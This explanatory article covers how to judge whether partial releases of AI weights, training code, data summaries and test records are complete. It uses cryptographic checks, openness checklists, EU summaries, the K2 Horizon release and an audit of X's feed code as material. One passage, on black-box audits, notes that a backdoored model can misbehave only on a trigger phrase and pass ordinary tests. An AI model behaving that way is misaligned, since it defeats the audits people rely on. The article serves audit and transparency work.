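# How to check whether a partial release of AI model weights, training code or evaluation records is complete

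## What is a partial disclosure, and what would make it complete?

A partial disclosure is a release of some, but not all, of the material that makes up or documents an AI system. It may be public, as when a company posts a model for anyone to download, or confidential, as when a company gives a regulator a risk report with some passages missing. Most disclosures are partial. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 language-model releases for 24 items of information about how the developer had trained the model. The most complete release supplied 18. In 27 of the 41, the developer published the model but little about how it was made. These releases supplied about five items on average, and none included the training code. Other disclosures leave out the model itself. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models trained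 on satellite imagery, found that 39% of papers released no model, and about half of those released only code.

Anyone who receives a partial release has to work out what is missing and whether the files they have are what the developer says they are. To do this, they need some idea of what the complete release would contain.

### The parts of an AI system

The central part of a release is the model's weights, the very long series of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a program runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts the weights after each batch. To use the weights, a person also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the numbers fill, and the inference code, which runs the network on an input. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which divides a full release into 17 components, counts as inference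 code everything needed to replicate the developer's own test scores, including any processing of the text before it goes into the model and after it comes out.

The record of how the weights were produced includes the training code, the settings, the data and the code that cleaned the data. Training usually runs in stages, and a full record covers each one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an unusually full release, lists six stages, from a first pass over general text to a last round of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The release includes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, for every stage. *OLMo* (2024) provides more detail within a single stage, with more than 500 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps, and the measurements logged during training. It also provides tools to reconstruct the order in which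 the data was used, since the same data in a different order will generally produce different weights. Even a release with all these parts may omit the running state that the training program keeps alongside the weights. Without that state, nobody can resume a run from where it stopped, as *PDE-OBS* (2026) warns users of its models for partial differential equations.

The public uses a service built around the model. The developer puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation and often adds filters that block certain questions or answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists other things an investigator would want after an accident: the logs, the document stores the model searches, the records of its calls to outside tools, and the configuration that connects these parts. The weights contain none of this, so someone who downloads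 a chatbot's weights and runs them may get answers that the chatbot would never give.

The last category is evidence about how the system behaves. A test harness is the program that puts questions to the model and marks the answers. A transcript is the full text of one such exchange, which scores only summarise. *The Model Openness Framework* rightly lists evaluation code, evaluation data and evaluation results as separate components, because a developer can easily publish only the results.

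### Why developers withhold parts

Developers have some good reasons to withhold material. Training code and data recipes are expensive to develop and cost almost nothing to copy. Protecting trade secrets may be the least public-spirited reason, but the law accepts it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents, but allows redactions needed to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Security is a stronger reason, because spammers, for example, can study a published spam filter to learn how to evade it.

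Misuse is a greater concern for weights than for code or test records, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Mistral AI, for example, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with them, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The potential harm had grown by 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would release the model only to selected organisations. OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a similarly small group, according to Axios'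 *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Test records can also enable misuse, because a transcript may contain a working attack that the model wrote.

Privacy and copyright mainly affect data. Web text contains many personal details, and a live service's logs hold whatever its users typed. Keeping the training data private only partly protects these people, since earlier research cited by Islam and Zaman recovered training text, including personal information, from a model's outputs. A developer may also hold a lawful copy of a book without having the right to distribute it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a model with public weights, code and data, identifies each dataset in the version used and refers users to the original providers for third-party material. This respects the licences, but the release remains complete only while the providers keep the same files available.

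A developer can also use any of these grounds to hide something merely embarrassing, and an outsider who sees only a gap cannot tell the difference. But nearly all of them are grounds for withholding contents, and they seldom justify hiding the fact that something is missing. Senate Bill No. 53 takes roughly this approach. A developer who redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and must keep the full text for five years.

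### Complete with respect to what?

A disclosure is complete if it contains everything in its declared scope, which is the developer's own statement of what the disclosure is meant to contain. A developer who promises only the weights and delivers them has therefore made a complete disclosure, though a small one. A careful developer also states what the scope leaves out. The inventory for *PDE-OBS*, for example, covers 441 models and includes a statement that it is no evidence about five additional ones. If the developer declares no scope, an outsider can use one of several existing openness checklists instead.

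If a release is judged only by its own scope, the developer can make it look complete by narrowing that scope. Islam and Zaman found this pattern in Llama, Meta's family of models. The report on the first Llama named the sources of the training data and gave the share of each. Later reports gave broad descriptions or shares by category. Someone who read only the Llama 3.1 report, and judged it by its own scope, would not notice that Meta used to disclose more.

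It helps to split the question of whether a disclosure is complete into four parts. *Coverage* means that every item in the declared scope or on an agreed list is present. *Identity* means that the disclosed model or code is the same as the one in use. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the feed-ranking code that the social network X published, note that outsiders cannot confirm this from the code itself. *Derivation* means that the disclosed code and data produced the disclosed weights. *Exhaustiveness* means that no other relevant item, such as another dataset, training stage, model version or test run, remains undisclosed.

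A release can easily have some of the four without the others. For example, an invented company, Tarn, runs a chatbot and announces a release of eight files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| readme.txt | The declared scope: a list of the other seven files |
| weights.bin | The final weights |
| model.py | Architecture and inference code |
| train.py | Training code |
| settings.txt | Training settings |
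| corpus.txt | Training data |
| harness.py | Test questions and the program that marks the answers |
| transcripts.txt | 300 test exchanges |

Suppose all eight items arrive, so coverage holds. But the chatbot has since moved to a newer model, so identity fails because customers no longer talk to the model in weights.bin. Derivation fails because corpus.txt leaves out a set of purchased textbooks that Tarn used in training. Exhaustiveness also fails, because the textbooks and the newer model are undisclosed.

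Or suppose that weights.bin and model.py match the chatbot's own files exactly, which confirms that the released model is the one the chatbot uses. This time, transcripts.txt is missing. The file train.py is a tidy rewrite that Tarn never used, and it produces different weights. A second round of tests, with worse scores, is on a company laptop and was not released.

Derivation can also be the only condition that holds. For example, anyone who runs train.py on corpus.txt gets exactly weights.bin, but harness.py is missing and the chatbot runs on a successor model that Tarn has not published.

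A release that fails one of the other questions tends to fail on exhaustiveness too, because whatever is missing usually exists somewhere. The exception is when the missing material has been lost by accident. Suppose a disk failure destroys Tarn's original training data and all the transcripts. Tarn publishes the seven files it can, with a corpus.txt that its staff pieced together afterwards, and puts its chatbot back on an older model that it had already published in full. Tarn is now hiding nothing, but a promised file is absent, the chatbot doesn't run on weights.bin, and the published data did not produce the published weights.

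All of these versions have another gap, because Tarn's list didn't include a system prompt or filters. A release could pass the coverage check without giving any information about either.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

Several methods for answering these questions rely on a few tools from cryptography and hardware design. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any length. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two properties that make hashes useful. Nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash. Any change to the file changes the hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence it begins ef537f25.

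If a downloaded file has the hash that the developer declared, the file is the one the developer meant. The release report for *PDE-OBS* records matching hashes for 20,167 data files and 6,477 files in its model collection. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Before republishing their files in September 2026, the developers removed identifying details from some of them, which changed the hashes but not the models' numbers. They also published a table that links each old hash to its new one. Without that table, an outsider might wrongly conclude from the different hashes that the models differed.

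A commitment is a hash published in advance. Say that Tarn finishes its tests on 1 March but does not want to announce the result yet. It writes "The model failed 41 of 300 tests", adds a long random string, hashes the two together and posts the hash. In June it publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result matches the March hash, Tarn has not changed the sentence since. Without the random string, a rival could discover the result early by hashing all 301 possible sentences and seeing which one matches. Password systems add random strings for much the same reason, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains. In April 2026, Anthropic used hashes in this way for security flaws that were still open to attack. It published hashes of the details and promised to release the details themselves once fixes were in place.

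Tarn's commitment does not show that the model failed 41 tests. It also doesn't stop Tarn from posting hashes of ten different sentences in March and revealing only the most flattering one in June.

A developer can commit to many files at once with a Merkle tree. Tarn hashes each of its eight files, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the step to get two, and then one. That last hash is the root, which "represents the entire structure", in the words of NIST's *Merkle tree* entry. Tarn can later show that weights.bin was among the eight by revealing only that file and three other hashes from the tree. For a million transcripts, twenty hashes are enough. Checking the root doesn't reveal whether Tarn left a file out of the tree.

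A hash identifies a file, but checking identity requires knowing what a machine is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter what is inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* lists its three attributes as data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Such hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code and files it loaded. If Tarn ran its chatbot this way, a customer could compare the hash in the attestation with the hash of weights.bin. The customer would then be relying more on the chip's maker and on the isolation holding than on Tarn.

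A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. NIST describes it as a way to prove that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The statement might be that weights with a certain hash produce a certain answer to a certain question. Tarn could prove this to a sceptic without showing the weights. The proof would cover only that answer and would not show whether other customers' answers come from the same model.

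### How far in an outsider can see

The access a developer grants determines which of these checks a third party can carry out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the internal signals as the system computes, and can train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system's history and surroundings, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Usage varies, however. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" to mean having logs, system prompts and configuration without the weights, so an auditor can't tell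 from the term alone what a developer is offering.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit. Queries can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a particular phrase appears will pass almost any ordinary test. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also point out that outsiders cannot distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of its filters, which matters for partial releases. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and so cannot predict what the published weights would do without the filter.

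White-box access removes much of this difficulty, but it does not reveal the model's history. According to a table by Casper and colleagues, an auditor who has all the weights still cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. Evaluating these requires outside-the-box access, and questions of derivation and exhaustiveness are mostly about the same material.

Black-box access still helps an auditor confirm that the model being examined is the one in use. A downloaded weights file may belong to a model that nobody uses any more, whereas a query goes to the service itself, provided the auditor uses the same service as everyone else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination and shows how that system behaves in practice.

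Developers' main objection to deeper access is that an auditor might leak a model or a trade secret. Casper and colleagues take this risk seriously and suggest ways to reduce it. Auditors could analyze the model through a remote interface without receiving the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could also accept the confidentiality duties that already bind financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still described outside access to the most advanced systems as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, with access to source code, training data and internal test results "highly limited".

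## Against what list can a release be checked?

The easiest check needs no special access. An outsider goes down a list of what a full release would contain and marks each item present or absent, using the release itself or just its download page. This tests only coverage, but it soon shows which kinds of material the developer has kept back, even if the developer has declared no scope. Choosing the list is harder than using it, because existing lists disagree about training data, the part that developers most often withhold.

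### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework*, by White and colleagues, sorts its 17 components into three classes, each of which includes everything in the one below it. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, test results, a technical report, a model card and a data card. A model card is a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. Open Tooling adds the training, inference and evaluation code, the evaluation data and any supporting software. Open Science, the top class, adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper. Sample outputs and technical metadata are optional.

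Developers grade their own releases by listing every file and document that went into the model, matching each one to a component, and comparing its licence with a table of acceptable ones. The release gets the highest class for which it has every required component under an acceptable licence. A developer who published everything except a data card would get no class, because every class requires one.

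The licence rule suits people who want to reuse a model better than people checking whether a release is complete, since weights under a licence that bans certain uses can still be inspected. Datasets are an exception to the rule and count under any licence or none. The developer also lists the location and licence of components in a file called MOF.JSON. This file omits both the components that the developer withheld and those with the wrong licence, so a reader cannot tell why a component is missing from it. Anyone using the framework to look for missing parts should record presence and licence in separate columns.

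No central body confirms the grades, although users can file a dispute. White and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on developers being honest. They exclude the software that serves a model to the public, so a release could reach the top class without including a system prompt or a filter.

### Is a description of the data enough?

The Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to publish a model's weights and code, but allows "data information" in place of the training data. This must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, kept that rule in the final version of October 2024 after a long argument over the drafts.

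Copyright was the main argument for not requiring the training data. EU law lets developers copy protected works for text and data mining, which includes training a model, unless the owner has opted out, but it does not let them republish those works. Restricting the data to works in the public domain doesn't solve the problem, because a dataset on the internet has to be lawful everywhere people can download it, and copyright runs out at different times in different countries. One contributor to the Open Source Initiative debate pointed out that the earliest Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany because of a treaty from 1892. If the definition had required the data, developers of open models could not have relied on the mining exceptions, which would still have been available to developers of closed models.

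Other supporters had practical reasons. One developer pointed out that retraining even a small model was far beyond their budget. They would start from the weights if they wanted to change a model, and they might learn more about it from a good description than from the raw text.

On the other side, a programmer whose own code had ended up in the training data of several models objected that an easy right to use those models came at other people's expense. They also asked why someone who cared only about using and modifying a model needed the open-source label. A long-standing member of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, described a test that Debian applies in disputes about source code. If the original author has an advantage because they hold something everyone else lacks, the source is probably incomplete. The Debian member did not take a firm side, but a model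 whose training data only the developer holds seems to clearly fail this test.

For a completeness check, the objectors have the stronger case, even if the supporters are right about copyright. An outsider can confirm that a detailed description of the data exists, but cannot compare it with unreleased data. It is also hard to tell whether the description is detailed enough, because the only conclusive test is to build the equivalent system, which would cost roughly as much as the original. *The Model Openness Framework* avoids the problem by listing the data card and the datasets separately. A release that satisfies the Open Source AI Definition without its data would fall roughly into the framework's Open Tooling class.

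### Grading the EU's training-data summaries

EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. The Commission describes the form as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, text collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (text written by other models).

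The summaries are coarse. Developers must list all the large public datasets they used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They report sizes in bands. The top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), and Maynard's dataset comparing the summaries lists both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in that band. A developer can complete the form properly without naming a small dataset.

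Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade these summaries. They split the form into 242 small questions, with separate ones for whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. A half-answer to a question with weight 3 and a full answer to one with weight 1 would earn 2.5 points out of 4, or 62.5%. The evaluator counts optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who fill them in, but skips fields that don't apply. The averages become two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and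 understand it).

By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries to grade.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

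Only Microsoft's document failed. It had no section on user data, and Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored well on formatting, with 87% for the transparency of the document itself, but its section on public datasets scored less than 4%. The file was titled only "Data Summary", and Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary.

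The other grades also need careful interpretation. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and could fill in the form easily. Hugging Face built its model from an earlier one that the summary did not describe, but the evaluators took no points off because they were unsure what the law required. One person scored each summary and a second reviewed the scores, which is a weaker check than two people scoring separately. The scoring weights are also a matter of judgement.

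Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had criticised OpenAI and Google for giving only very brief descriptions of their data in model cards. The position had not changed by 4 March 2026, when the researchers published *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the months before the Commission could enforce the rule.

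Most of those companies have published something since. In July 2026 Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. That month *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, reported 39 summaries, including summaries from Anthropic and Mistral.

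The increase from 11 to 39 probably reflects both new documents and better searching. The AI Accountability Lab found some of the summaries only by accident, on pages well away from the models' other documentation, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page. This makes it hard to prove that a summary doesn't exist. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models for which the group "could not discover" a summary, which is more accurate than saying they have none.

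California has its own list, in force since January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* sets out its 12 categories, which include whether the developer bought or licensed the data and when it was collected. The law does not define how much detail is enough, so two developers could give very different amounts of detail for the same categories.

### Bills of materials and signed files

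These checklists are for human readers. A software bill of materials lists a program's parts in a form that other programs can read, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for each part's origin, version, licence and hash. The bill can also name the model a developer started from, which would have helped with Hugging Face's summary. A MOF.JSON file is a very simple version without the hashes.

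A program can check a download against such a list in seconds. The list also needs protection, because anyone who can swap a file can usually edit the list beside it. Model signing provides that protection. The developer hashes every file in the release, writes the hashes into one document, and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, then hash the files they received and compare. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a free tool for this in 2025. Signing takes a developer almost no effort, and the main burden on the recipient is the time it takes to hash several hundred gigabytes.

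Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot company, signs its eight files, and a website hosting a copy loses transcripts.txt. The signature check fails and identifies the missing file. If Tarn had left out transcripts.txt before signing, the check would pass, because it only detects changes made after the developer signs.

### A weights-only release, line by line

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, launched six language models called K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. MBZUAI (2026) described all six as "fully open", with weights, code, training data and methodology.

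The download pages from around the launch were less uniform. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* described the data, training code and evaluation resources for the model with 7 billion weights as already public. *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offered a checkpoint from an earlier stage and noted that the final one was still to come. For the flagship, with 375 billion weights, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* stated that the final checkpoint was out and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code would follow. The flagship was therefore a weights-only release at launch, which made it incomplete by the standard of MBZUAI's own announcement.

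In November IFM published a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), with an inventory of the whole release. The table shows the flagship's grades against the 17 components in September, based on the download page, and in November, based on the report.

| Component | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Open Model** | | |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes, 758 GB |
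| Technical report | No, only a blog post | Yes |
| Evaluation results | Scores only | Scores; no raw outputs in the inventory |
| Model card | Yes | Yes |
| Data card | No | Yes, within the report |
| Sample outputs (optional) | No | None in the inventory |
| **Open Tooling** | | |
| Training code | Promised | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Named in the page header, not described | Yes |
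| Evaluation data | Mostly public tests, some without a version number | Mostly public tests |
| Supporting software | Partly | Yes |
| **Open Science** | | |
| Research paper | No | The report can serve as one |
| Datasets | Promised | First training stage only |
| Data preparation code | Not mentioned, unless part of the promised "recipe" | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised | Yes, 68 |
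| Metadata (optional) | Some | Some |

In September the flagship earned no class. It missed the Open Model class because it had no data card and only a blog post in place of a technical report, though most people would call it an open model. The much larger gaps in its data and training code did not affect the grade, so the individual lines are more informative than the class.

By November most of the lines were full, but the datasets line was doubtful. IFM had published 21.6 terabytes of data from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gets most of its knowledge. For the later stages, which include about 1.9 trillion more tokens of mid-training, *K2-Horizon* refers readers to the programs that regenerate the data. *The Model Openness Framework* counts data from every stage, and accepts links to raw datasets along with the code that processed them. Regenerated data is a poor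 substitute, because a program that writes text with a language model seldom produces the same text twice. On a strict reading, the flagship reaches only Open Tooling. A stricter grader would deny it even that, because the framework also requires the raw outputs of the tests and the training program's running state, and the inventory has no line for either.

This is still far more than most developers release. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to grade on this line because its developers publish the training data itself. Apertus's developers leave third-party material with its original providers, so the grade depends on when someone checks. Anyone who grades a release should date the result and keep a copy of what they graded. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a PDF of each summary in case the developer changed it.

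### Missing items inside a full category

An inventory with totals allows further checks. The checkpoint counts for the six K2 Horizon models add up to the stated 380, and the training runs add up to the stated 58. The code table has 18 entries, but the stated total is 17 repositories, perhaps because two entries share one. The report also has sections on public sources and on multilingual data, but neither has its own row in the table of five datasets. The text may well be in one of the five, or still with its original publishers. An outsider would have to ask IFM where it is, and would not have known to ask without the inventory.

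A dataset that the developer never mentions leaves no such trace. Tarn's corpus.txt, for instance, omitted the textbooks that the company had bought for training. The file is there, so the datasets line is full. A bill of materials would list the file, and a signature would confirm that nobody had altered it since signing. On the EU form, Tarn could answer "no" to the question about private datasets. The evaluator would then skip the fields that follow and, with only the form to go on, would have no reason to take off a point. To discover the textbooks, someone would have to test the weights for signs of them or see Tarn's receipts.

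## What can released code reveal about what is missing?

An auditor can sometimes find Tarn's textbooks more easily. Suppose settings.txt tells the training program to read two files, corpus.txt and textbooks.txt, but the release contains only corpus.txt. Anyone who reads the settings will see that a file is missing, even though Tarn never mentioned it. Developers often leave traces like this because a program has to name every file, service and setting it uses. A dead end is a place where code that is in use depends on something the release doesn't contain.

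Finding dead-ends requires only the published code and some patience, but few researchers have tried it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, which found only one that had inspected source code directly. Their own audit, from November 2026, covers the code that X (formerly Twitter) has published for its For You feed, the page of recommended posts that users see by default. AI models rank the posts in this feed, and X's language model, Grok, can label them.

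### Walking backwards from the feed

The public code repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied has about 615,000 lines, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take far too long and would still not reveal the values and models that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead start from the finished feed and work backwards in five steps.

1. List the components to inspect. X's help pages and the posts of its engineers and executives describe which parts are live or new. Bekavac and Mayer use these statements only to decide where to look, and base every claim about the code on the code itself.
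2. Find the code that assembles the feed, and follow its connections to each component on the list.
3. Check that the running pipeline can reach the component. If nothing in the pipeline calls it, set it aside.
4. Trace every signal the component uses back to its source, until the trail either ends inside the repository or leaves it.
5. Put the component into one of four inspectability classes, and record each dead-end.

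| Class | What the release contains | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but X sets the values elsewhere | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or private model | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
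| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

For a Class II component, an auditor can tell what the code does but not how strongly it acts. For a Class III component, the auditor can see which signals the hidden service returns but not how it produces them.

The repository's history also shows exactly what was new in X's September 2025 update, which X delivered as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to find definitions and follow references between files, then verified each claim themselves. With similar help, a small team can probably audit a large repository at modest cost.

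### One reply, traced through the code

Bekavac and Mayer show how the classes work by following a single post, a reply by a user with a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription. The system is scoring the reply for a viewer who does not follow that user.

The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed. It finds this reply through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II), and several sources search indexes that X has not released (Class III). The system then drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. Those rules are written into the code (Class I).

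Next, the system looks up whether the reply's author has a blue checkmark, how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, what labels Grok has given it. All three come from services outside the release (Class III).

A model called Navi then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the post or reply to it. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results. These ranking weights are separate from the millions of weights inside the model. The release includes neither Navi nor the production values of the ranking weights. The system then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. But 0.75 is only the default in the code, and X may use another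 value.

If X has switched them on, four filters now remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters but can't see why Grok labelled a post. Finally, the system adds about twenty other modules, such as advertisements, at fixed positions among the remaining posts. One is a video carousel that depends on a product whose code is entirely absent (Class IV).

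The auditor has traced the reply through the whole system but still cannot tell whether the viewer would see it.

### Thirteen dead-ends and 36 false ones

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the code that the feed uses. Four concern how X scores posts and accounts: Navi, Phoenix (an alternative ranking model), the services that match posts to interests, and the data behind the reputation scores. Three concern Grok, including the definitions of its labels. In four more, the code relies on a list, an index or a whole product that X maintains elsewhere, such as the table of evergreen posts that X selects for extra routes into the feed. The last two are the production values of the ranking weights and the switches that turn components on and off.

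All 30 ranking weights default to 0.0. These are clearly placeholders, because they would make the weighted sum for every post zero and leave the feed with no order. The 0.75 for replies is harder to interpret because it is a plausible number. An auditor should report it as a default, not as the value X uses.

Some references to missing code would stop the program from running. The file that lists X's feed products uses a component that is not in the repository to create the missing video product. X's own introduction to the code, Twitter's *X's Recommendation Algorithm*, also states that most components come with build files, the instructions for turning source code into a working program, but that there is no top-level build file. Anyone who wants to assemble the whole system would first have to write the missing parts.

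The reachability check matters because a repository can contain code that the company no longer uses. X rebuilt the feed in 2025 around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in place. These old files refer to 36 settings that the current version doesn't define. Bekavac and Mayer found the name and default value of every one in the July 2023 version. X had since removed the definitions but not the code that used them. Someone who only searched for undefined settings would mistake these for dead-ends and report 36 hidden controls.

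One of these false dead-ends was a setting that let verified authors reach strangers without the usual requirement that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author. Others controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the reachability check could have accused X of secretly running the exemption and the filters in 2025, even though the released feed no longer reaches either.

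The age of the code does not reliably show whether it is still in use. The released notification service still calls a component from 2023 that, by default, puts posts by authors with blue checkmarks first. The 2023 feed also multiplied those authors' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else, but these explicit boosts are gone. The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, so it may affect a post's score, but the code does not show by how much or in which direction.

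The check is limited because it follows the connections in the published code, and X may connect things differently on its servers. For example, one of Grok's labels marks a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics and it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the code can also log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, together with the viewer's user ID. Unreleased services could read those logs, so the label could have another use even if the comment is right about recommendations.

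### The artefacts that would close the gaps

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four changes. The simplest is a list of the production values, including the 30 weights and the switches, which would move many components from Class II to Class I. They also want documentation for the parts that use Grok, including the prompts (the instructions X gives the model), the training objectives and the accuracy of each label, which would move the labels from Class III to Class II. The third is a reachability manifest that marks which pipelines are live, so that auditors would not have to work this out themselves. Finally, they want X to update the public code in step with the code it runs. X's owner, Elon Musk, said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release.

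Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor could not reproduce past decisions without the stored labels. X labels each post once and stores the result, and a language model may label the same post differently on a second run.

Some questions need a more specific request. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest measuring how much a blue checkmark affects a post's score by asking for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. Researchers may be able to make such requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, and they can use a list of dead-ends in the released code to identify what to ask for.

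All these results describe the September 2025 code. X published a rewritten system in a separate repository in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not study it, because their work had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the older system.

### What X has released since 2023

X first published its code in March 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but found no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The trained models, their data and many of the settings were missing, but a companion repository included the weights given to different kinds of engagement. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it.

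Published weights go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that X had already changed the file once since the release and that people could use the weights to game the feed. The September 2025 update added the code that handles Grok's labels, but set all the ranking weights to zero and left out the model that produces the labels.

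On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code for recommending posts and advertisements within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X announced the release on 20 January. The new system ranked posts with a model whose design X had adapted from Grok-1, an earlier language model with public weights. uk0's *X For You Feed Algorithm* preserves a copy of the January introduction.

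In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said that it gave a pretence of transparency because nobody could really use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model that the code needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may produce a biased feed regardless of the code around it. X had also removed the engagement weights "for security reasons", so outsiders could learn less about them than from the 2023 release.

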